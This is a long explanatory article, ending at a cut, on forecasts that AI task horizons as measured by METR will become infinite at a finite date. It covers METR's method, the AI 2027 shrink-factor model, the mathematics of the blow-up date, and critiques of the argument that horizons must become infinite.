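# Superexponential forecasts of AI task horizons that reach infinity at a finite date

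## What a task horizon measures and what a superexponential fit assumes

A task horizon measures how hard a task an AI agent can complete, expressed as the time the task takes a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon at the 50% level succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The current measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since used the paper's chart of this trend to estimate when AI will be able to take over software work.

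The simplest way to extend the chart is to assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. Some forecasters assume instead that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so their curve reaches infinity on a particular date. How seriously to take that date depends partly on what METR is measuring in hours.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues give examples from the original suite of 170. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

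METR measures how long a task takes by paying software engineers, machine learning specialists and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. Where METR has no usable human time, someone estimates one. Most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only five. Both the timings and the estimates have large errors. In a March 2026 analysis of its own modelling choices, METR judged that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

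The agent, an AI model plus software that gives it tools, then attempts every task several times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the score the humans achieved.

That gives a success rate for each task, and METR plots these rates against the logarithm of human time. Very short tasks sit near 100% and the rates fall off as tasks get longer. Through the points METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, the agent's success curve:

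p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes humans time t, and log is the natural logarithm. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which p equals 50%, and the slope, β, governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For any other reliability level p, the horizon is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which at 80% is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

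METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply values close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With these values, the curve gives a success rate of 82% on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The 50% horizon is 12 hours, but the 80% horizon is 12 hours times 0.099, or about 71 minutes, so a horizon means little without its reliability level. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

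Task length enters the formula only through its logarithm, so the formula assumes that difficulty rises as much from 3 minutes to 30 minutes as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the AIs was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon can grow quickly from 3 to 30 minutes without any unusual gain in underlying ability, and a forecaster who treats every doubling as equal progress may mistake this uneven difficulty for a change in the trend.

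### What a horizon is not

The hours in a "12-hour horizon" measure how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI system can work unattended. The two are easy to confuse. An article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, described METR as testing "how long" AI systems "can autonomously handle" difficult tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explicitly rejects that reading. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they can often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error.

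An agent can run for a week and still fail most two-hour tasks, so its running time does not determine its horizon. METR also doesn't count bulk work as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. The steps of a long task in METR's sense must depend on each other, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

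The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as attempts. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

METR expresses horizons in the time taken by people who are new to its tasks, which are self-contained pieces of software, machine learning and security work. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A horizon measured in newcomers' time is therefore longer, possibly much longer, than the same horizon measured in an expert's time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at data from inside two AI companies in November 2026 and found that AI reached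 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for vague or unsolvable requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Naam says people had expected expertise alone to produce a gap of up to tenfold, so something else, probably the messiness of real work, accounts for the rest.

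### How precise the numbers are

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% task horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The interval is so wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks and none longer than about 30 hours. In the worked example above, the agent still succeeds more than a third of the time at 30 hours, so METR has no tasks long enough to measure how its success rate falls beyond that point. The estimate therefore relies on the assumed shape of the curve where data are missing, which can produce odd results. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though this performance was strictly better, because removing those few failures on easy tasks allowed the curve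 to fall more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the figure to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

In May 2026 METR added an estimate of roughly 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. METR has since moved to longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability update of 20 November 2026, came with a new version of the chart. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 30-hour limit therefore applies to Time Horizon 1.1, the suite used for the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview estimates.

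### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Growth is exponential when the horizon's doubling time stays the same. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, exponential growth is a straight line. Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last, which makes the line bend upward.

These forecasts use one kind of superexponential growth, in which each doubling time equals the previous one multiplied by a constant, the shrink factor r. With r = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table starts both versions at a horizon of 12 hours with a first doubling of 100 days. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not taken from any forecast.

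| Doubling | Horizon reached | Constant: days taken | Constant: days since start | r = 0.9: days taken | r = 0.9: days since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 48 hours | 100 | 200 | 90 | 190 |
| 3 | 96 hours | 100 | 300 | 81 | 271 |
| 4 | 192 hours | 100 | 400 | 73 | 344 |
| 5 | 384 hours | 100 | 500 | 66 | 410 |

After five doublings, when the horizon is a little over two working months, the two curves are 90 days apart. That gap would be hard to detect with confidence intervals as wide as METR's.

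The two schedules differ widely later on. The twentieth doubling, which brings the horizon to about 6,000 working years, arrives after 2,000 days at a constant pace and after 878 days with r = 0.9. The infinitely many doublings that remain on the shrinking schedule take 122 days in total, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon on day 1,000, its blow-up date.

The forecast horizon reaches infinity at a finite date because the fit assumes that every doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction, including doublings far beyond anything METR can test. Shrinking doubling times alone don't guarantee this result. If the doublings took 100 days, then 50, then 33, then 25 (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), growth would be superexponential, but the total time would increase without limit and the horizon would stay finite on every date.

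### Where the shrinking version came from

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development up to and beyond superintelligence. The accompanying timelines forecast introduced the fixed shrink factor to AI forecasting. It aimed to predict when the "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could match the output of a company's coders if they were all as good as the company's best, worked 30 times faster and were 30 times as numerous. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, recalled giving 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. His newer model gives superexponential growth about 90%, though it measures doublings in computing input rather than calendar time.

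METR had already tested a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, in its March 2025 paper, and an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better. The case for shrinking doubling times rests less on past data than on an argument about skills. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that an agent needs more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to tasks of a hundred thousand years, because planning and learning carry over from one long project to the next. Lifland adds that an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must reach infinity somehow.

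Someone who accepts a superexponential curve still has to say when it reaches infinity. Daniel Filan, interviewing Lifland, asked why 2027 was a more reasonable year for that than 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the method, because the shape of the curve is very hard to set. He said he had set it from his own sense of how hard various jumps in task length are, with some weight on fitting past data. Critics object that the blow-up date is then largely a judgment, even though it looks like a measurement. The original forecasters also disagreed with each other. Their median dates for the superhuman coder ranged from October 2027 to January 2032, each from a full simulation that included other factors besides the curve.

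AI 2027's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. It was off by months, since Naam, a critic of the forecast, gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 as four hours. The gap had looked much larger when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against the line and could not see how any model would close an eightfold gap in time. The Mythos result does not establish that growth is superexponential, because a steeper straight line would also pass through that point, and the point lies at the edge of what the suite could measure.

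## Calculating the date at which the horizon becomes infinite

To find the blow-up date, a forecaster needs T0, the time the first doubling takes, and α, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The shrink factor r is 1 − α, and the curve reaches infinity after T0/α. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 100 days and r = 0.9, so the curve reaches infinity after 100/0.1, or 1,000 days.

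### Adding up the doublings

The first doubling takes T0, the second takes T0 · r, the third takes T0 · r², and so on. Call the total time for n doublings S:

S = T0 + T0 · r + T0 · r² + … + T0 · r^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by r moves every term one place along:

r · S = T0 · r + T0 · r² + … + T0 · r^n

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the first term of one and the last term of the other. That leaves S · (1 − r) = T0 · (1 − r^n), so:

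S = T0 · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, r^n approaches zero as the number of doublings n grows. With r = 0.9, it is 0.35 after ten doublings and 0.005 after fifty. The total time therefore approaches T0/(1 − r), which equals T0/α. With α = 0.1, infinitely many doublings take as long as ten doublings at the initial pace.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, supplied the values for AI 2027. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and put the doubling time in March 2025 at 4.5 months. In the runs with superexponential growth, they made each doubling take 10% less time than the last, a figure they chose largely by judgment. The doubling times sum to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on 1 January 2029, counting from 1 April 2025.

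These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The full simulation also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so the same progress takes fewer calendar months, and many runs reach very long horizons sooner than they would under the formula alone.

### From a date to a curve

The sum also gives the horizon on any date before the blow-up. Setting S equal to the elapsed time t and rearranging gives r^n = 1 − αt/T0. Taking logarithms gives the number of doublings completed by then:

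n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln r

The horizon after n doublings is the starting horizon H0 times 2^n. Substituting for n gives:

H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln r)

Lifland and Jurkovic described the rule in words, and their code contained the sum but not this curve. The formula comes from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long blog post by a pseudonymous computational physicist. With the AI 2027 values, and t in months, it becomes:

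H(t) = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 4.5 months the bracket is 0.9, and 0.9 to the power −6.58 is 2, so the horizon has doubled to 30 minutes, as expected. The table shows later values on the curve alongside those for a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. A working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, as in Lifland and Jurkovic.

| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, constant doubling time |
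|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 1 working week | 7.3 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| 1 working year | 13.0 | 33.5 | 58.3 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 working years | 22.9 | 41.0 | 103.2 |
| Infinite | no limit | 45.0 | never |

Because the exponent is −6.58, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^6.58, or about 96, each time the remaining time halves. This is why the curve looks moderate for so long. The horizon is still only 24 hours at 22.5 months, halfway to the date at which it becomes infinite. Halving the remaining time again brings it to a little over a working year, and a third halving brings it to 109 working years.

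The curve this formula produces differs from the line on AI 2027's well-known chart. The formula reaches four hours after 15.5 months, in July 2026, whereas the line on the chart reaches four hours by the end of 2025. The chart's caption also gives a shrinkage of 15% per doubling, not 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the line was meant only to give a rough sense of the model and was not generated by it. Anyone who wants to check the forecast's curve against new measurements should therefore calculate it from the formula.

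After 45 months the bracket is negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. titotal calculated the horizon for 2030 and got −2,542 − 11,372i, but the figure depends on the start date and the unit. From a start on 1 April 2025, the formula gives −366 − 1,449i hours for 1 January 2030. Moving the start back to 1 January 2025 changes that to −84 − 334i hours. No agent can have a complex horizon, so the formula has no meaning beyond the blow-up date, and a forecaster has to stop using it before then. Lifland and Jurkovic stop when the horizon reaches the length they think a superhuman coder needs, so their simulation never has to evaluate the formula past the blow-up date.

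### The starting horizon drops out

T0/α does not depend on the starting horizon or the target. titotal pointed out that, on this curve, an AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. With the AI 2027 values of T0 and α, it would do so about two hours before the horizon became infinite.

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 had tried something similar on the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

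An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is almost 36 doublings behind an AI with a 15-minute horizon. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would take more than 13 years. With shrinking doubling times, they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months, from month 37 to month 45. The peak of the forecast barely moved because it came from the superexponential runs, where the delay is limited in this way. Those runs made up only 40% to 45% of the total. Most of the others used a constant doubling time before the research speedups, and they delayed the median to 2035.

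titotal didn't claim that the result made the curve invalid. A formula that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation over a short period. But this is a strange formula to pick without strong evidence for its particular shape, and titotal found none in the forecast.

Lifland first replied that the model had clearly responded to the change, since medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different. He later agreed that its behavior at very low starting horizons was probably wrong. He said the parameters were in effect hard-coded to the current horizon, because he would have given rapid superexponential growth a much lower chance if AIs had been starting from such short tasks. He also called the implementation crude. In a May 2025 update to his and Jurkovic's forecast, he replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that rises with the horizon. This moved the median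 date for the superhuman coder back by five months in the version of the model that extrapolates horizons.

The forecasters later expanded their answer, arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to later dates. If the 10% rule held down to 15 nanoseconds, the doubling time there would be 4.5/0.9^35.8, or about 196 months, and the horizon would become infinite in 163 years instead of 45 months.

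That answers the nanosecond test well, but it doesn't help if the measured horizons are wrong. Suppose METR's horizons are all 18 times too long, the largest gap Kwa and colleagues found between newcomers and staff who knew the code. Dividing every horizon by 18 leaves the doubling times unchanged, so the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't move. A ten-year horizon arrives 2.9 months later on the AI 2027 curve, compared with almost 19 months later if the doubling time is constant. Assuming that doubling times shrink therefore removes most of the effect of such an error on the forecast, along with most of the effect of disagreement about how long a horizon the superhuman coder needs.

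With r = 0.9, raising the target horizon a thousandfold uses up 65% of the time left before the horizon becomes infinite. Going from ten working years to 10,000, for example, takes 5.3 of the remaining 8.1 months. On AXRP, Filan suggested that once the curve is heading to infinity, a thousandfold increase adds only a few seconds. Lifland broadly agreed but said it depended on how strong the superexponential growth is. With r = 0.9, the increase takes seconds only if the curve is already seconds from reaching infinity.

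### How the date moves with T0 and α

The time to the blow-up depends only on T0 and α, not on the starting horizon. The table gives this time for the AI 2027 doubling time of 4.5 months and for the two ends of Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval, 2.5 and 9 months. The last column gives the time for the horizon to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years.

| α | Blow-up, T0 = 2.5 months | Blow-up, T0 = 4.5 months | Blow-up, T0 = 9 months | Ten-year horizon, T0 = 4.5 months |
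|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 months | 450 months | 900 months | 68 months |
| 5% | 50 months | 90 months | 180 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 25 months | 45 months | 90 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 17 months | 30 months | 60 months | 28 months |
| 20% | 12.5 months | 22.5 months | 45 months | 22 months |

With α at 10%, the uncertainty in T0 alone means the date at which the horizon becomes infinite could fall anywhere from May 2027 to October 2032. An error in α changes the date most when α is small. In the middle column, lowering α from 10% to 9% delays the date by five months, while lowering it from 2% to 1% delays it by almost 19 years.

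The date at which the horizon reaches a finite length depends much less on α. When α falls from 10% to 1%, the blow-up date moves from 45 months away to 450, but the date of a ten-year horizon moves only from 37 months away to 68. With a constant doubling time, reaching a ten-year horizon would take 73 months. Lifland made a similar point on AXRP about a shrink factor of 0.99 in his newer model, which applies the factor to computing input instead of time. Growth is still superexponential, but there aren't enough doublings for the effect to compound much. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by decades about the blow-up date while differing by only a year or two about when any horizon they could observe will arrive.

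The original simulation drew T0 from a range but fixed α at 10% in every run, which titotal thought was crazy for such an influential number. Lifland added uncertainty about α in May 2025, and his median moved by only a month. The median can barely move even if α is important, because a range on both sides of 10% makes some runs faster and others slower, and the two effects can largely cancel.

Changing the central value matters far more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warned about the version of the shrink factor in the AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast. He wrote that this factor could by itself move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's whole human coding staff. Kwa suspected that task horizons are too poorly defined for anyone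 to estimate the factor precisely, and he left superexponential horizon growth out of his own model.

A forecaster can also calculate the time left from any later point on the curve. After n doublings the next one takes T0 · r^n. Since r^n equals 1 − αt/T0, the length of the next doubling at time t is:

D(t) = T0 − αt

The remaining doublings also form a geometric series. Its first term is D, the length of the next doubling, and its sum is D/α, which is the time left until the horizon becomes infinite. So the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero on that date. With α = 0.1, it gets one day shorter for every ten days that pass.

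Rerunning the forecast from a later start date requires a new doubling time as well. titotal noticed that the forecast's code seemed to take its start date from the computer's clock. If someone reran it six months later with T0 still at 4.5 months, the blow-up date would slip by six months, even if progress had followed the curve exactly. On the curve, the doubling time should by then have dropped to 3.9 months, which leaves 39 months until the original blow-up date.

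A similar mistake is possible when choosing T0. T0 is the length of the next doubling, but doubling times measured from data describe past doublings. If the latest doubling took 4.5 months, the next should take 4.05, and the blow-up is 40.5 months away. If 4.5 months is the average of the last five doublings, the next should take 3.2, and the blow-up is 32 months away. Lifland and Jurkovic reached 4.5 months by weighing a seven-month doubling time since 2019 against 3.5 months since the start of 2024, then used it as the length of the next doubling. Their estimate of the current pace is defensible, but the same 4.5 months could give blow-up dates more than a year apart, depending on which doublings it describes.

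### Which curves reach infinity

The horizon becomes infinite at a finite date if the sum of its infinitely many doubling times is finite, because every doubling then happens before that date. A constant shrink factor is only one way to meet this condition. If the sum is infinite, only a finite number of doublings happen before any given date, so the horizon on that date is finite.

Five schedules that all begin with a doubling of 100 days show how little the early doublings reveal.

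| Length of the nth doubling | First five doublings, in days | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | no limit |
| 100/n | 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 | no limit |
| 100/n² | 100, 25, 11, 6, 4 | 164 days |
| 10% shorter each time | 100, 90, 81, 73, 66 | 1,000 days |
| Half as long each time | 100, 50, 25, 13, 6 | 200 days |

Grouping the doublings shows why the total time under the 100/n schedule has no limit. The third and fourth doublings together take 58 days. The next four take 63 days, and the eight after those take more than 50, because each lasts at least 100/16 days. This grouping can continue indefinitely, with each group twice as large as the last and adding at least another 50 days.

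If the nth doubling takes 100/n² days, all the doublings together take a finite time. For every n above 1, 1/n² is less than 1/(n−1) − 1/n. These differences add up to 1, because each subtracted term cancels the first term of the next difference, so all the doublings after the first take less than 100 days in total. With the first included, they take exactly 100 · π²/6 days, or about 164.

The 100/n schedule also has shorter doublings than the 10% schedule from the second doubling through the 34th. Starting from 15 minutes, 34 doublings bring the horizon to about two million working years, which the 100/n schedule reaches on day 412 and the 10% schedule on day 972. Yet only the 10% schedule reaches infinity at a finite date. A sharp upward bend at horizons of hours or months is therefore not evidence that a curve will do so, since that depends entirely on how long the doublings take at horizons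 nobody can test.

titotal ran into this with METR's actual data, fitting two curves with three parameters each. One had a constant shrink factor, with H0 = 9.5 minutes, T0 = 0.3855 years and α = 8.38%, so it blows up 0.3855/0.0838, or 4.6 years, after its start. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", is an exponential with the square of time in its exponent. Its doubling times eventually fall roughly as 1/√n. That is slower than 1/n, so their sum has no limit and the curve never blows up. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the first curve gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a few months.

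The schedule in which each doubling takes half as long as the last is the ordinary hyperbola. With r = 1/2, α is also 1/2 and the exponent ln 2/ln r is exactly −1, so the formula becomes:

H(t) = H0 / (1 − t/(2 · T0))

When each doubling takes half as long as the one before (r = 1/2), the horizon follows a hyperbola. It is inversely proportional to the time left and becomes infinite after 2 · T0. This curve steepens much faster than AI 2027's. Over ten doublings, the last is 512 times shorter than the first, compared with only 2.6 times shorter when r = 0.9. The hyperbola's poor fit in 2025 gave METR good grounds to reject r = 1/2, but r = 0.9 would have produced a much gentler bend that is far harder to distinguish from a straight line.

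## Judging the argument that an AI's horizon must become infinite

METR's data can't yet distinguish slightly superexponential growth from exponential growth, so the case for a curve that reaches infinity rests mostly on reasoning about what a horizon is. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Hilton called it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project mostly agreed about the data and said that the reasons for a superexponential were conceptual. One of those reasons is that planning and learning carry over from one long project to the next.

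Another appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post on the model that replaced the AI 2027 forecast. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. Some future AI will beat people at coding tasks of every length.
2. An AI's horizon is the task length beyond which hiring a person is the better choice.
3. That AI will therefore have no finite horizon.
4. Today's horizons are finite, so the trend must reach infinity by the date that AI arrives.

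An exponential curve never gets there, so if the premises hold, growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

The argument needs a single future AI that beats people at tasks of every length. It is easy to accept this claim by confusing it with a weaker one, that for every task length there will eventually be an AI that beats people at it. Exponential growth is enough for the weaker claim, since the horizon passes any given length on some date, but under exponential growth no single AI's horizon ever passes every length.

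*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the argument somewhat begs the question. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, one can conclude either that growth will be superexponential or that the current trajectory doesn't lead to superintelligence. The post leans toward the second conclusion, but allows that AI development may switch trajectories soon. The objection is fair, because the argument can't make anyone more confident that the horizon will reach infinity at a finite date than they already are that AI will become better than people at tasks of every length.

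### Two definitions of a horizon

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, defines the horizon used in the argument in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's post. An AI has a horizon of X if you are "better off hiring a human" for coding work that takes people much longer than X, and better off with the AI for work that takes them much less time. This section calls X the crossover horizon.

METR's horizon is instead tied to a fixed success rate. Kwa and colleagues use people to time the tasks but don't compare the AI's performance with theirs. Filan gave an extreme example on AXRP, in which only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. METR times only the people who succeed, so these would count as one-hour tasks. An AI that succeeded at 30% of them would have a 50% horizon of under an hour, even though it would be far better at them than almost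 anyone.

The crossover horizon also depends on cost, because it concerns whether to hire an AI or a person. Suppose an AI completes a task 30% of the time for $10, and a person completes it 90% of the time for $1,000. Anyone who can recognize a failed attempt should try the AI first, even though the task is beyond its 50% horizon. If failures are hard to spot and expensive, the person may be the better choice even for tasks well within the AI's 50% horizon.

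The argument works for the crossover horizon but not for METR's. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded this in the original AI 2027 forecast, in a passage titotal quotes. METR bases the horizon on an AI's own success rate, not on whether it outperforms people, so the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling on longer tasks. The forecasters thought extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth, but they weren't sure how much this applied to the range they were forecasting.

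The difference between the two kinds of horizon matters because the forecasts start from METR's numbers. The AI 2027 curve starts at 15 minutes, which is a fixed 80% horizon. Someone who starts there and then uses the crossover argument to justify a horizon that reaches infinity at a finite date has changed definitions partway through, unless the two kinds of horizon become infinite together.

Lifland said on AXRP that some future AI would be very likely to finish almost any task faster than the best person, and that its success rate would then be close to 100% at every task length. He prefers to assume that a person always finishes a task eventually, because with unlimited time they could try every possible strategy. On that assumption, an AI that beats people at every length must almost always succeed, and both horizons become infinite. But the people METR tested failed more often on longer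 tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still fail most of the long ones.

### A model with two crossing lines

Under the December post, the AI Futures Project pointed a skeptical reader to a toy model that Kokotajlo had posted on LessWrong. It shows how a crossover horizon can become infinite without any sudden change in the AI. The model treats performance on a task as a straight line in the time spent on it. The AI knows a lot, so it starts ahead, but it gains less from each further hour than a person does. For a person and an AI who have each worked for time t:

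Person's performance = a_H + b_H · t

AI's performance = a_A + b_A · t

Here a is performance at the start and b is the gain per hour. The lines cross where the two are equal, which gives the crossover horizon:

t* = (a_A − a_H) / (b_H − b_A)

The top of the fraction is the AI's head start, and the bottom is how much faster the person improves. As the AI's slope approaches the person's, the bottom approaches zero and t* goes to infinity.

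Suppose a person starts at zero and gains 10 points an hour. The AI starts at 40 points and gains 2 an hour, and each year AI developers raise its hourly gain by 2 points.

| Year | AI's gain per hour | Person's gain minus AI's | Crossover horizon | 1 / horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 hours | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 hours | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 20 hours | 0.05 |
| 3.5 | 9 | 1 | 40 hours | 0.025 |
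| 4 | 10 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 4.5 | 11 | −1 | infinite | −0.025 |

The AI's gain per hour keeps rising at the same pace through year four, even as its horizon becomes infinite. The reciprocal of the horizon falls in a straight line through zero, and after that the formula gives a negative time. At year 4.5, for example, the lines cross at minus 40 hours, before the work begins, so the AI is ahead on tasks of every length. Similarly, the height a projectile reaches becomes infinite as its launch speed approaches escape velocity, though the speed itself stays finite.

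The horizon in the table takes two years to double, then one year, then half a year. It follows the hyperbola, with r = 1/2, whereas the AI 2027 curve has r = 0.9. For the toy model to produce r = 0.9 with a fixed head start, the difference between the slopes would have to be proportional to the time left raised to the power 6.58. It would fall from 8 points an hour to 0.08 in the first two years, then take two more years to reach zero. The model gives no reason to expect that pattern.

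The shrink factor doesn't have to be constant either. If the head start also grows, by 10 points a year, the blow-up still comes in year four. But the second doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the first, the third takes 0.67 times as long as the second, and the ratio keeps falling toward one half. A forecaster who measured the early doublings and assumed a constant shrink factor would predict too late a date for the blow-up.

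The same two lines can also produce exponential growth. Suppose the difference between the slopes halves every year, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, instead of falling by 2 a year. The AI's slope then approaches the person's without reaching it, and the horizon doubles every year, from 5 hours to 10, 20, 40 and so on. If the AI's slope never gets above 9, the horizon never exceeds 40 hours. The horizon therefore becomes infinite only if the AI's slope reaches the person's, which is the argument's starting assumption about future AI.

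Kokotajlo wants more data on how AI performance rises with time spent, whether that slope has been improving, and how far it is from the human slope. He said in the AI Futures Project's post that such data could change his view substantially in either direction.

### Crossing points in METR's data

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another LessWrong post, measured something close to a crossover horizon. METR had recorded how often its human testers succeeded as well as how long they took. The post fitted a success curve to the human results and found where each AI's curve crossed it. This crossing compares success rates, not costs.

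For GPT-5, the curves cross at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. There, both GPT-5 and the testers succeed about 36% of the time. Across models, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The author also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, with a test that penalizes the hyperbola for its extra parameter. The test strongly favored the hyperbola for the crossing points, by 0.99 to 0.01, and slightly favored the exponential for the 50% horizons, by 0.55 to 0.45. The author warned that these results are sensitive to which models the test includes.

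Claude Opus 4.5 came out when the analysis was mostly complete. Its success curve falls at nearly the same rate as the human curve, so the two cross only at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million working years. The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had crossed the human curve at 440 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was under five hours.

The Opus 4.5 crossing at 3.7 million working years need not mean that a blow-up is in progress, because the fitted human success rate at that length is about five in a million. An AI can match people at almost every length in this sense simply because both nearly always fail. The result also depends on how hard the people tested tried, and METR has said that they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The fitted human curve gives a 22% success rate at 16 hours. When the author raised that to 50%, to represent better-motivated people,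 the Opus 4.5 crossing fell to 36 minutes, slightly shorter than the Codex model's.

The projected blow-up date moved much less, from September 2026 with the measured human curve to December 2026 with the stronger one. A fitted hyperbola steepens so quickly that even a large change in the human baseline shifts the date by only a few months. This stability comes from the choice of curve and doesn't mean the crossing points are reliable.

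A commenter noticed that these success curves are straight only when plotted against the logarithm of task length. If their slopes converge steadily, the logarithm of the crossing point follows a hyperbola, rather than the crossing point itself. With the gap between the curves at one minute held fixed, the doubling times are then proportional to 1/(n(n+1)), where n is the number of doublings above one minute. GPT-5's crossing is about eight doublings above a minute. From there, the next doubling takes about 0.8 times as long as the last, and this ratio rises toward 1. The doubling times still add up to a finite total, so the crossing point becomes infinite at a finite date, even though the doubling times don't shrink by a constant factor.

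### Whether superhuman ability needs an infinite horizon

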